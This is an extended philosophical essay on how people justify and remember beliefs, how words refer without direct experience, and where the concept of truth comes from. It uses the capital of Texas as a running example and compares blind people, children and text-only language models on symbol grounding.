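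People who get a capital wrong often name a bigger city, such as Sydney for Canberra or Detroit for Lansing, Michigan, but size doesn't explain every mistake. In *General knowledge norms*, Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) updated a set of questions from 1980 that psychologists use when they need facts of known difficulty. They gave 300 questions to 671 college students, according to Kent State University's *Kent State Research Shows Surprising Shifts in U.S. Knowledge*. Discover Magazine's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980* reports that 30 per cent of people wrongly named Baghdad as the capital of Afghanistan and 21 per cent named Budapest as the capital of India. Perhaps the first group had often heard of Baghdad as a capital in wartime news and had forgotten which war it was.

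In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used state capitals to study how groups get answers wrong. According to Risk Frontiers, each statement people judged named a state's most populous city as its capital. RetailWire reports that only about a third of a group of MIT students correctly denied that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) The students expected even fewer people, about 23 per cent, to deny it.

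The researchers proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict, which here is the correct one. The method works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg tend to know that many others will say Philadelphia, while those who think it is Philadelphia expect most people to agree. MIT News reports that the method made 22.2 per cent fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. Evidently, people who are wrong about the capital can be about as confident as those who are right.

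### Forgotten evidence

If the woman has forgotten her reasons, what justifies her belief now? Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence. Gilbert Harman discussed it in *Change in View* (1986). People rarely keep track of their reasons, and Harman thought they would be unwise to try, because the records would clutter their minds. If a belief were justified only as long as the believer could cite good reasons for it, people would have to give up most of what they learned at school. They might even have to give up their beliefs about their own birthdays, as on Locke's strict view. Chen (2014) notes in *Justifying Beliefs Acquired through Testimony* that she seems to have known her date of birth before she understood what an official document was, so she must have learned it from her parents.

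Harman concluded that people should give up a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were bad, but need not give it up merely because they have forgotten those reasons. The woman may therefore go on believing that Austin is the capital of Texas until she discovers, for example, that she learned this from a brother who made up the names of capitals. This is sensible advice about when to change one's mind, but it doesn't explain what distinguishes a good forgotten source from a bad one.

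Alvin Goldman made that distinction central in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer through reflection. In Goldman's example, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the New York Times. She still believes in them but has forgotten where she read about them and has seen no further evidence either way. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified, but would not be if she had read the same thing in an unreliable tabloid, even though her present state of mind would be the same.

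The same problem arises for Ruth and Paul, who are both forty and equally sure that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both learned it at nine, Ruth from a good teacher and Paul from a joke placemat in a restaurant. The placemat's printer had paired each state at random with one of its three best-known cities, and Paul ignored a warning on it that many of the answers were wrong. Both have forgotten their source, and neither has come across any evidence about the capital since.

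Memory preserves a belief's original justification. Tyler Burge, who defended the right to accept what others say, compares this to memory's role in a long proof, where a mathematician at line forty relies on line three without proving it again. In the same way, Ruth relies on whatever justified her belief when she was nine. Paul had a reason to distrust the placemat, so his belief was unjustified from the start, and holding it for thirty years has not justified it.

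In *The Problem of Memory Knowledge* (1999), Michael Huemer objects by adapting Bertrand Russell's idea that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who seem to remember a past. A duplicate of Ruth created five minutes ago would have had no lesson, and so would have no earlier justification to preserve. But it seems just as reasonable for her as for Ruth to answer "Austin". A defender of preservation has to say that the duplicate is making a mistake she has no way of detecting.

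Jennifer Lackey argues that memory can also produce knowledge. Suppose that on the day of Ruth's lesson, every newspaper in town wrongly reported that Texas had moved its capital. Ruth did not read them, but she easily could have, so her teacher's word was arguably not enough to give her knowledge that day. A week later the papers printed corrections, which Ruth also missed. She now seems to know the capital, although all she did was remember it. Defenders of the view that memory only preserves knowledge can reply that the lesson justified her belief all along, and that the false reports only kept it from being knowledge for a week.

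**Remembering gives new justification.** On this view, Ruth is justified because she now seems to remember that Austin is the capital and has no reason to distrust her memory. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman answered Goldman partly along these lines in *Internalism Defended* (2001). Paul seems to remember it in the same way, so he is justified too, but he doesn't know the capital because he is right only by luck.

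Some invented numbers show why this might be reasonable. Imagine a hundred people who are all sure of a state capital and have forgotten how they learned it. Ninety-five had good teachers, whose pupils are right 99 per cent of the time, and five relied on the placemat, which is right a third of the time. The proportion who are right is then:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.33 ≈ 0.96

Ruth and Paul cannot tell which group they belong to, so each could reasonably be about 96 per cent sure of their answer. Someone who knew about the placemat would give Paul's answer only a one-in-three chance of being right before looking it up. The calculation depends on how often confident people are right, and the MIT students' answers suggest that confidence is a much weaker sign of being right about Pennsylvania.

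Huemer also sees a difficulty here. At nine, Paul was not justified in believing the placemat. He became justified once he forgot the warning, even though he had only lost a reason for doubt. It seems wrong that forgetting could improve a belief. The best reply is to judge the boy and the man separately. The boy should have paid attention to the warning, but it is hard to say what the man of forty should do differently when someone asks him for the capital of Texas.

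Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Memory tends to yield true beliefs only if it starts with true ones, so the source matters too. The process leading from teacher to present answer is reliable for Ruth but not for Paul. This account gives the same verdicts as preservation but does not require that the learner ever had reasons. A three-year-old whose careful father tells her the stove is hot can be justified in believing it at once, and can stay justified after she has forgotten who told her.

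But it is unclear which process counts. Ruth and Paul are both "confidently recalling a state capital", which may be quite reliable. Only Paul is "recalling what a joke placemat says", which is unreliable. Goldman's verdict on Paul depends on choosing the second, narrower description, but Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists have no principled way to choose between such descriptions.

On all three answers, Ruth knows the capital and Paul doesn't. The answers differ on whether Paul is justified. He is now as reasonable as Ruth, but his belief is less well connected to the facts, because the printer would have put "Houston" on the placemat just as readily. Real people are seldom in Paul's position for long, because they keep seeing datelines and addresses that support "Austin". Even if they forget each one, their belief may no longer depend on their original source.

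### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Ruth and Paul are sure of their answer, but Colin Radford (1966), in *Knowledge—By Examples*, asked whether a person could know something without being sure of it, or even believing it. His example is Jean, a French-Canadian who says that he knows no English history. A friend, Tom, quizzes him anyway, and Jean gives what he takes to be guesses. He gets some wrong, but he gets right that Elizabeth I died in 1603. He had once learned the date and forgotten doing so. Radford argued that Jean knew all along that Elizabeth died in 1603, even though Jean did not believe it.

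A boy in a geography exam might likewise write "Austin", convinced that he is guessing, two years after a good teacher taught him the capitals. Schacter's patients are close to a real example of this. They said they were guessing when they answered "fireman", but they had heard the answer a few minutes earlier.

If Radford is right, the traditional analysis of knowledge is wrong, because it requires belief. David Armstrong replied that Jean does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603 but does not realise it. Keith Lehrer also defended the traditional analysis, but by denying that Jean knows. Ordinary speakers tend to side with Radford. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) described a similar student, Kate, who panics in an exam and thinks she is guessing. Of the people they asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 per cent said yes, but only 37 per cent of a separate group said she believed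 it. Critics answered that people may have taken "believes" to mean "has the thought consciously in mind", which is not true of Kate.

The boy is also a difficult case for the three accounts of memory. His lesson justified his belief and memory kept the answer, which counts in his favour on the preservation account, but his conviction that he is guessing seems to be a reason to distrust the answer. On the second account he has no justification, because he has no sense of remembering anything. A reliabilist could attribute "Austin" to a good teacher and a sound memory, which are reliable, or to writing down whatever comes to mind in an exam, which is not.

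In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions tend to run away until we tie them down by working out the reason, and that this makes knowledge more valuable than true opinion. The boy could easily lose his true opinion, since he would probably cross out "Austin" if the pupil beside him whispered "Houston". Ruth would keep her answer, but so would Paul, so her firmness cannot be what makes her answer knowledge.

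## How words get meaning without direct experience

Ruth, Paul and the boy in the exam all answered "Austin", though none of them had ever been there. They could be right or wrong about the city only because the word they used referred to it. A word's grounding is whatever connects it to the thing it refers to, and a word can be well grounded even if the belief it expresses is poorly justified. Paul learned a usable name for the city from a joke placemat, even though the placemat gave him no good reason to believe anything about Texas.

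### Acquaintance and description

Bertrand Russell, in *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description*, distinguished two ways of having something in mind. A person is acquainted with an object if she is directly aware of it. For Russell, people are acquainted with the colours they see, the noises they hear, and general notions such as yellow or "before", but not with physical objects. On this view, even a lifelong resident of Austin is acquainted only with the sights and sounds he connects with the city. People know everything else by description, as the one thing that fits a phrase such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire".

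Russell supposed that most people think of Bismarck through a description. He held that proper names usually stand in for descriptions, which vary from speaker to speaker. Bismarck's friends would have used different descriptions from later readers of history, but they could all talk about him because their descriptions fitted the same man. Russell said the same of place names. A woman might use "Austin" as short for "the city where the Texas legislature meets", while her brother might use it for "the city where my friend went to college".

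Russell's central principle is that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything in it. His main reason was that nobody can make a judgement without knowing what the judgement is about. Applied to the woman, the argument runs:

1. She understands the sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas".
2. She can understand a proposition only if she is acquainted with all its parts.
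3. She is not acquainted with Austin.
4. So the city itself is no part of what she understands, and she must be thinking of it through a description.

The description can apply to a particular city only if it leads back to a particular thing she has experienced. In Russell's example of Bismarck, the German statesman, this is usually "a testimony heard or read". So although Russell traces all understanding back to experience, the experience may be of a teacher's voice or a printed page.

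It is hard to say which description the woman is using. If all she knows about Austin is that it is the capital of Texas, her belief would be that the capital of Texas is the capital of Texas, which she could have known without a teacher. Russell could suggest "the city called Austin", since he was willing to think of Julius Caesar as "the man whose name was *Julius Cæsar*", but that description also fits a city in Minnesota. "The city my teacher called Austin" would fit only one city, but the woman has forgotten her teacher.

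### Names and experts

In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that names do not need descriptions to refer. Suppose a pupil's only belief about Austin is that it is the largest city in Texas. If "Austin" were short for that description when he used it, the name would refer to Houston, and his sentence "Austin is the largest city in Texas" would be true. But the sentence is false, because he is talking about Austin.

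On Kripke's account, people name a thing, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. A speaker can use the name for that thing without knowing anything that distinguishes it from others or remembering where they heard the name. The chain for "Austin" goes back to the Texans who renamed Waterloo. Kripke adds that each new speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. For example, a girl who names her hamster "Austin" because she likes the sound does not have this intention, so she starts a new chain.

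Gareth Evans objected that a name can change what it refers to even if everyone intends to preserve its use. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Europeans misunderstood it and used it for the island, as everyone now does. Kripke's chain account therefore needs at least some addition about how people go on using a name. Residents, postal workers and officials use "Austin" for the same city every day, so a stray misunderstanding elsewhere is unlikely to change what the name refers to.

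Hilary Putnam gave a similar account of general words. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong. His word refers to beeches because he defers to others, including experts, about which trees it applies to. In Putnam's most famous example, a distant planet is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community.

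Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. In his 1979 example, a man believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, he accepts the correction and doesn't claim to have meant something else by "arthritis". His mistaken belief was therefore about arthritis all along. Similarly, a pupil may think that a state's capital is its largest city and name New York City as the capital of New York. If he accepts that the answer is Albany because the government sits there, he was already using "capital" with its ordinary meaning, though he misunderstood it.

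Deferring to others about what a word means requires some understanding of the word, though philosophers disagree about how much. Putnam thought that someone who uses "elm" should at least know that elms are trees. A three-year-old who repeats a parent's sentence about Austin may not even know that a capital is a city.

These accounts explain what the woman's words refer to better than Russell's does, but they explain less about what she understands when she uses them. A speaker who deferred to others for the meaning of every word could talk about elms, capitals and arthritis without understanding any of her sentences. Russell may therefore be wrong to require experience for each individual word, but a person's vocabulary as a whole may still require it.

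### How many words need experience

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead to more Chinese characters, and she could look them up for ever without learning what any of them meant. She would need to learn some words in another way.

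Harnad's 2025 commentary, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, describes two ways to learn what words mean. In direct grounding, a learner acts on things, finds out whether she did the right thing, and gradually learns which features matter. A toddler can learn to tell a wax apple from a real one by biting both, and then the word "apple" is easy to learn. In indirect grounding, someone gives her a definition made up of words she already understands. She can learn "zebra" without seeing one if she knows "horse" and "stripes".

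Researchers can estimate how many words need direct grounding by treating a dictionary as a graph, in which an arrow runs from each defining word to the word it defines. Here is a tiny dictionary of seven words, leaving out grammatical words such as "a" and "that":

- capital: a city that governs
- govern: to rule
- rule: to govern
- city: a big town
- town: a small city
- big: not small
- small: not big

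None of the other definitions uses "capital", so the researchers can set it aside for the learner to look up later. The other six words form three pairs in which each word is used to define the other: "govern" and "rule", "city" and "town", and "big" and "small". The learner must already understand at least one word in each pair. If she has learned "rule", "town" and "big" from experience, she can work out "govern" and "small", then "city", and finally "capital". She needs at least three words to learn all seven, because with only two she would know neither word in at least one pair.

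The same method works for a real dictionary. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues repeatedly removed words that weren't used to define any others, until about a tenth of the dictionary remained. They then looked for the smallest set of words that would break every remaining circle. Harnad calls this a minimal grounding set and says it may contain as few as 1,000 words, which are among those children learn earliest. A dictionary can have many such sets. In the small dictionary above, for example, "govern" could replace "rule" in the set.

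The figure shows what definitions can do in principle, but few people could recognise a beech from a dictionary entry. The method covers only how definitions depend on each other, so it does not show that experience can teach every word in the set. It does show that most words need no direct experience of their own. "Capital" can easily be one of them. An atlas can then introduce "Austin" to someone who already understands "city", "north" and "river".

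### What blind people know about appearances

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. If someone told her that marigolds were yellow, she might repeat the sentence but think yellow was a texture. Research with people blind from birth gives a better idea of what they can learn about appearances without sight.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people online. The in-person participants received cards with animals' names in Braille or print. They ranked animals by size and by height, sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked which of three animals differed most in shape from the other two.

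On average, the blind and sighted groups ranked the animals in almost the same order by size and height. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos. Blind participants made fewer fine distinctions, and only the sighted consistently judged giraffes taller than elephants. When sorting the animals, the groups agreed closely about shape (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and skin texture (0.77), but much less about colour (0.35). Sighted participants made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, while the blind group showed no such pattern.

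Blind and sighted participants agreed least about animals' colour and most about their shape. If blind people had learned about appearances mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which was easier to describe. Sighted participants could describe their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, but their labels for shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people had mainly inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was.

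The blind participants' mistakes support this. Ninety per cent knew pigeons have feathers, but half thought hippos have fur and 30 per cent thought elephants do, a good guess for most mammals. Asked for the odd one out among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. Fifty-five per cent of blind participants said sharks have scales, as one would expect of fish, while 75 per cent of sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

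These inferences still relied on testimony, since the blind participants had presumably heard that hippos are mammals or that ostriches are birds. But they used it to work out things that perhaps nobody had ever told them.

The result for colour has other possible explanations. Locke could say that a sighted person who hears "polar bears are white" connects "white" with a remembered colour, while someone born blind connects it only with other words. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful*, replied that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours. If so, blind people may have difficulty because others seldom have a reason to say that crows are black, though they easily could.

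Most blind adults agree that school buses are yellow, which they can learn only by being told. They also understand a good deal about colour beyond such facts. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind and sighted people agreed that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind also understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why.

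Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested this kind of reasoning by asking how many colours an object was likely to have. Nineteen blind and 59 sighted adults judged 60 objects in matched pairs, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colours suited the purpose of only one object. Both groups estimated more colours for that object, by about the same amount. Individual blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for sighted participants. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

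Sight still affects the details of people's concepts. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), researchers asked blind and sighted people to convey concepts through silent gestures and to list their features. The two groups shared much of their knowledge and differed most about animals. Blind people made fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but not for objects they could handle. People from either group might convey "banana" by pretending to peel one.

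The woman's sentence about Texas contains both an arbitrary fact and a concept that people can reason about. She cannot work out from general knowledge that the capital is Austin rather than Waco, just as she cannot work out the colour of school buses, so somebody has to tell her. Even if she has never seen a capital, she can work out why a state needs an agreed place for its legislature to meet and what would go wrong if officials disagreed about where it was. A visit to the Capitol would teach her what the dome looks like, but that matters much less to the meaning of "capital" than colour does to the meaning of "yellow".

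### The octopus on the cable

People born blind can touch, hear and move, so their words for appearances rest on a great deal of other experience. A language model that has trained only on text has no such experience. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it could not learn meaning either. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable but cannot see the islands. It learns to predict their messages and eventually takes one person's place, as Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, retells the story. The argument behind it goes roughly like this:

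1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as sounds or letters, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. The octopus has access only to form.
3. Form alone does not reveal what lies outside language.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what the messages mean.

If the islanders often discussed Texas, the octopus could learn to send "Austin" whenever one of them asked for the capital. It would not know that Austin was a place with streets, or even that places on land existed.

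Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to be exposed when one islander, chased by an angry bear, asks how to defend herself with some sticks and the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Language models now answer such questions sensibly, so this part of the story no longer describes them well. But the models' training text contains far more about bears than two islanders would ever send each other, and a useful answer does not by itself refute the claim about meaning.

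The third premise is more doubtful. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that centuries of observation and research have given human texts a structure that reflects the world. Someone can use existing knowledge as evidence for further knowledge without repeating the original observations. Their argument would also apply to the woman, whose evidence about Texas came from other people.

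Relations between words can also contribute to meaning. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, a 2025 post, summarises an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that people understand "postage stamp" largely through its connections with payment, letters and delivery. "Capital" has similar connections with government, law and voting. Models trained only on text have learned from such connections that red is closer to orange than to green. The post also notes that model training has changed since 2020. Developers now often reward models for completing tasks, which gives the models feedback on what they do. This weakens the comparison with an octopus that only listens, but rewarding a model for writing a working program does not give it direct contact with Texas or apples.

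Harnad denies that such models have any grounding. In his view they cannot even learn from definitions, because definitions help only someone who has already learned enough words through experience. The woman has never dealt with Austin, but she has dealt with houses, roads and people who gave her orders. A model has no such foundation. Harnad would look for grounding in a robot that could act on things and recognise them as people do, not in a system that only converses. He calls it cheating that models draw on an enormous body of text written by people whose words were grounded.

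In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because they operate on text that people have already connected with the world. They expect this to work for subjects where the training text contains enough accurate and consistent examples, and state capitals are one such subject.

Harnad accepts that a system without grounding could still teach people new words. If a model defines "capital" for a child in words she already understands, she can learn what "capital" means, just as she could from a printed dictionary. In his view, the words in the definition need to be grounded only for the learner.

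### Whether a model's words refer

Harnad's argument concerns understanding, but a person may refer to something with a word they hardly understand. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply Kripke's and Putnam's accounts of reference to language models. In their first example, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail does not refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Then a student, Luke, reads the same sentence in a short article and sends it in a text message. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, and it is all Luke has heard about Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because he learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

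A model can train on the article that Luke read and produce the same sentence. Like Luke, it has no experience of Peano. In the octopus argument, the model's input is treated as mere form, but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words already have a history of use. That history can connect a word to its referent even if nobody knows the history. They therefore think the question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They do not claim to have proved that it does, but they think its conversation makes it look more like Luke than like the ants.

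Kripke's condition about intention is the main difficulty. The girl with the hamster stopped referring to the city because she intended to use "Austin" differently. If a model has no intentions, it cannot intend to keep the old use either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this objection. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the necessary intention may be very slight. Small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or their linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even such a slight intention.

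They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to hold conversations and writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that his words refer to things outside. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. But Izzy has a mind and presumably wants to get out, so his case does not show that a system without a mind could refer.

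Words can also refer when the thing that carries them has no intentions. The road sign outside Austin has none, but the officials who put it up did. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly distinguish between a model's words referring and the model itself referring. A model is a harder case because no person composed the sentences it produces. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a model's words may refer even if the model does not belong to a speech community, because its output depends on whether its training text was intelligible.

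"Austin" in a model's answer seems to refer to Austin, at least in the way it does in a computer-compiled index. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that an inherited history of use explains how a model's words may connect with earlier human uses, but leaves much else about their reference unexplained. Reynolds adds that a model's words can refer without enabling the model to notice a new mistake.

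### Which parts of a concept text supplies

Even if a model's words refer to things, the model may lack much of what people associate with those words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words and compared the results with existing human ratings. The ratings included how pleasant a word's meaning is, how easily people can picture it, and how much they experience it through each sense or part of the body.

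GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness both had correlations above 0.90 with human ratings. Across emotion, ease of picturing and similar features, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the senses and bodily movement, it was 0.35 and 0.57. GPT-4 improved most on features related to sight, and its correlation with human ratings of visual experience was 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues suggested that training on images explained the improvement, but they acknowledged that little was publicly known about how the two models differed.

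Later results make that explanation less certain. Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about colourfulness to a version of GPT-4 that they described as trained only on text. Its answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants. For the difference within each pair of objects, its answers agreed with those of blind participants (0.6) but not reliably with those of sighted ones (0.23). It also explained its answer about instruction manuals by writing "Most I've seen usually have a base color", which shows that text can closely imitate a report of experience.

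*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models trained with images and similar text-only models on contrasts between sensory words. Most scored between 50 and 70 per cent, and the models trained with images did no better than the text-only ones. The best result, 72 per cent, came from BERT, an older text-only model. Words for visual qualities were among the hardest for most models. Adding images to a model's training therefore does not guarantee that it will use sensory words more like people do.

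"Capital" is an abstract word, but people connect abstract concepts with social life, emotions and bodily feelings as well as with other words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two experiments on the properties people name for such concepts. All the evidence pointed to a large, consistent difference between people and models in how they ground abstract concepts. However, the researchers found internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models, so the models may contain more of this information than their answers show. Someone who has spent a morning waiting in a government office could tell a child something about capitals that few dictionaries mention, but neither of them would need it to name the capital of Texas.

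## Where the human concept of truth comes from

A classmate tells the girl that the capital of Texas is Houston, and she answers, "That's not true." The word "true" isn't specific to Texas, and she could also use it to dispute a claim about the classmate's age or what is in his lunch box. Her teacher may have taught her that the capital is Austin, but she already had the concept of truth before that lesson.

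Having the concept of truth is different from knowing truths. A dog that has seen its owner put a ball in a cupboard knows in some sense where the ball is, but it probably never considers whether its own belief is true. A woman who forgot all her school geography after a head injury could still understand the question "Is it true that Austin is the capital of Texas?" At a minimum, having the concept means understanding that what someone says or believes can differ from how things are. A child can understand this before she uses the word "true", since she can express the difference with "no" or "it isn't".

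### One sentence and four accounts

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proposed a test for definitions of truth. A good definition should imply every sentence of this form:

"Austin is the capital of Texas" is true if and only if Austin is the capital of Texas.

"Austin is the capital of Texas" is true if and only if Austin is the capital of Texas. This statement links a claim about a sentence to a claim about a city, though it looks trivial because the same words occur twice. The link is easier to see with a foreign sentence. "Austin ist die Hauptstadt von Texas" is true if and only if Austin is the capital of Texas, and someone who knew no German could learn something from being told so. Tarski did not offer any single statement of this kind as a definition of truth. Philosophers with very different theories of truth accept such statements but disagree about what, if anything, explains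 them.

Correspondence theorists say that the sentence is true because it matches a fact. Their definition does not mention experience, and a sentence about the Earth's core can match the facts even though nobody will ever go there. But to grasp truth as correspondence, a person needs some idea of a world that does not depend on what people say about it. She plausibly gets this idea from dealing with things that turn out differently from what she expected.

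Coherence theorists say that a sentence is true if it belongs to a system of beliefs that fit together. This is a stronger claim than saying that coherence justifies beliefs, and it seems to fail Tarski's test, because a large and consistent set of mistaken atlases would make "Houston is the capital of Texas" true even though Houston is not the capital. Defenders reply that the only system that matters is the one people would reach after considering everything, including their observations. Even so, someone could grasp the bare idea of coherence only by comparing statements with each other.

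Pragmatists define truth by what beliefs do for the people who hold them. William James argued in 1907 that an idea becomes true when experience confirms it. He added that people accept most truths without checking them, much as shopkeepers accept banknotes. For example, people assume that Japan exists without having been there. But he thought this practice would fail if nobody had ever checked anything directly. The woman's belief about Austin fits this picture well, except that the final check is reading section 58, not looking at the city.

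*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an online post, makes a similar proposal in reply to people who describe beliefs as a map and reality as the territory. It suggests that the map consists of predictions and the territory of experience, so a true map is one that predicts what people will experience. The post also objects that the correspondence theory of truth has to assume that a territory exists.

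Yudkowsky, who does think of beliefs as a map, has an example that counts against this proposal. If someone sends a photon, a particle of light, towards the empty space between galaxies, the universe's expansion will eventually make it impossible for the photon to return. After that, nobody's experience could depend on whether it still exists. Yet it seems true that the photon continues on its way. Austin's old name, Waterloo, would raise the same problem if every record of it had burned.

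Deflationists think that Tarski's sentences contain nearly everything there is to say about truth. In 1927 Frank Ramsey argued that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered. The word is still useful because it lets people agree with statements without repeating them. The girl can say "Everything on the teacher's list is true" instead of reciting fifty capitals. On this account, she grasps the concept if she is ready to move from the quoted sentence to the unquoted one and back. She might learn to do this entirely through conversation.

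Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he observes that "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" could be rephrased as "Jane believes the sky is blue; also, the sky is blue". But he thinks people need a general notion of truth to state rules about beliefs on any subject, such as the rule that looking carefully tends to make beliefs more accurate. Without such a notion, an animal can still change its expectations when it is surprised, but it cannot think about how to form better beliefs.

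Only pragmatists make experience part of what truth is. Correspondence theorists can give it a role in how people learn the concept, while coherence theorists and deflationists do not need it. But a definition of truth does not show how children learn to use the concept.

### The argument from cases a child can check

The case for experience can be set out without choosing between these theories:

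1. Children first meet "true" and "false", or simpler words that do the same work, where they can look for themselves.
2. There they learn that what someone says can differ from how things are.
3. Anyone who has grasped this difference has the concept of truth.
4. People then apply the same concept to claims they cannot check for themselves, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas.
5. So the concept that the woman applies to Austin comes from direct experience, even though her belief about Austin does not.

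When a father tells his daughter that there are biscuits in the tin, she can open it and check. If it is empty, she can see that what he said doesn't match what is there. A child who had only ever heard claims about state capitals could compare each claim only with other claims.

A sceptic may object that the girl with the tin is in the same position. She cannot step outside her own mind to compare her father's words with the tin itself, so she is only comparing his belief with hers. Yudkowsky accepts that the comparison happens in her head but denies that this makes it arbitrary. Light from an untied shoelace enters a person's eye and changes what they believe, even if they were sure they had tied it. Likewise, the girl did not choose to believe that the tin was empty, and she may have badly wanted to believe her father.

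### What infants and small children notice

Infants react to false statements before they can say much themselves. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* describes an experiment in which Melissa Koenig and Catharine Echols (2003) showed sixteen-month-olds pictures of a chair, a duck, a cat, a ball and a shoe. With each picture the infants heard a label, such as "That's a shoe." In one condition all the labels were right, and in another they were all wrong. Infants looked longer at a person who gave wrong labels than at one who gave right labels, but they didn't look longer at a loudspeaker when it played wrong labels.

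The loudspeaker is an important control because infants who had only noticed that an unusual word went with the picture of a cat should have reacted to both sources in the same way. The infants seem to have expected people in particular to name things correctly. But a long look is weak evidence that an infant has the concept of falsity. She may find the speaker's behaviour odd without thinking that the speaker said something false, just as she might stare at a man wearing a shoe on his head.

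Even here, the infants relied on more than their eyes. An infant can see a cat, but she learned from other people that it is called a cat. When she catches a speaker in a mistake, she is checking the speaker against both the animal in front of her and the speakers she heard before. This complicates the first premise of the argument, because some of the earliest cases a child can check also depend on testimony.

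Two-year-olds will say "no" to a false label. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, traced the next steps in six studies with 140 children. Two-year-olds could use a negative to rule out one of two possibilities, as when someone hears that a ball is not in the box and looks in the cup. Three-year-olds could notice when a representation did not fit what it was supposed to represent, and could treat beliefs and statements as false for this reason. Four-year-olds could also handle a double denial. From a sentence like "It is not true that it is not true that the ball is in the cup", they concluded that the ball was in the cup.

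This last inference requires a child to think about a statement about another statement, which is close to what adults do with the word "true". Two further studies found that the children did not confuse being mistaken with failing to get what one wants. The two usually go together, since a man who looks for his keys in the wrong pocket is mistaken and also doesn't find them.

Mascaro and Morin also point out that children find it hard to treat what people tell them as false until they are nearly five. This was true of the three-year-olds who kept looking for a sticker where an adult wrongly said it was. They may understand in principle that a statement can be false but fail to apply this to the adult in front of them. Pasquini and colleagues mention a related suggestion, that not fully understanding false beliefs makes three-year-olds worse at choosing between an accurate speaker and a mistaken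 one than between an accurate speaker and an ignorant one.

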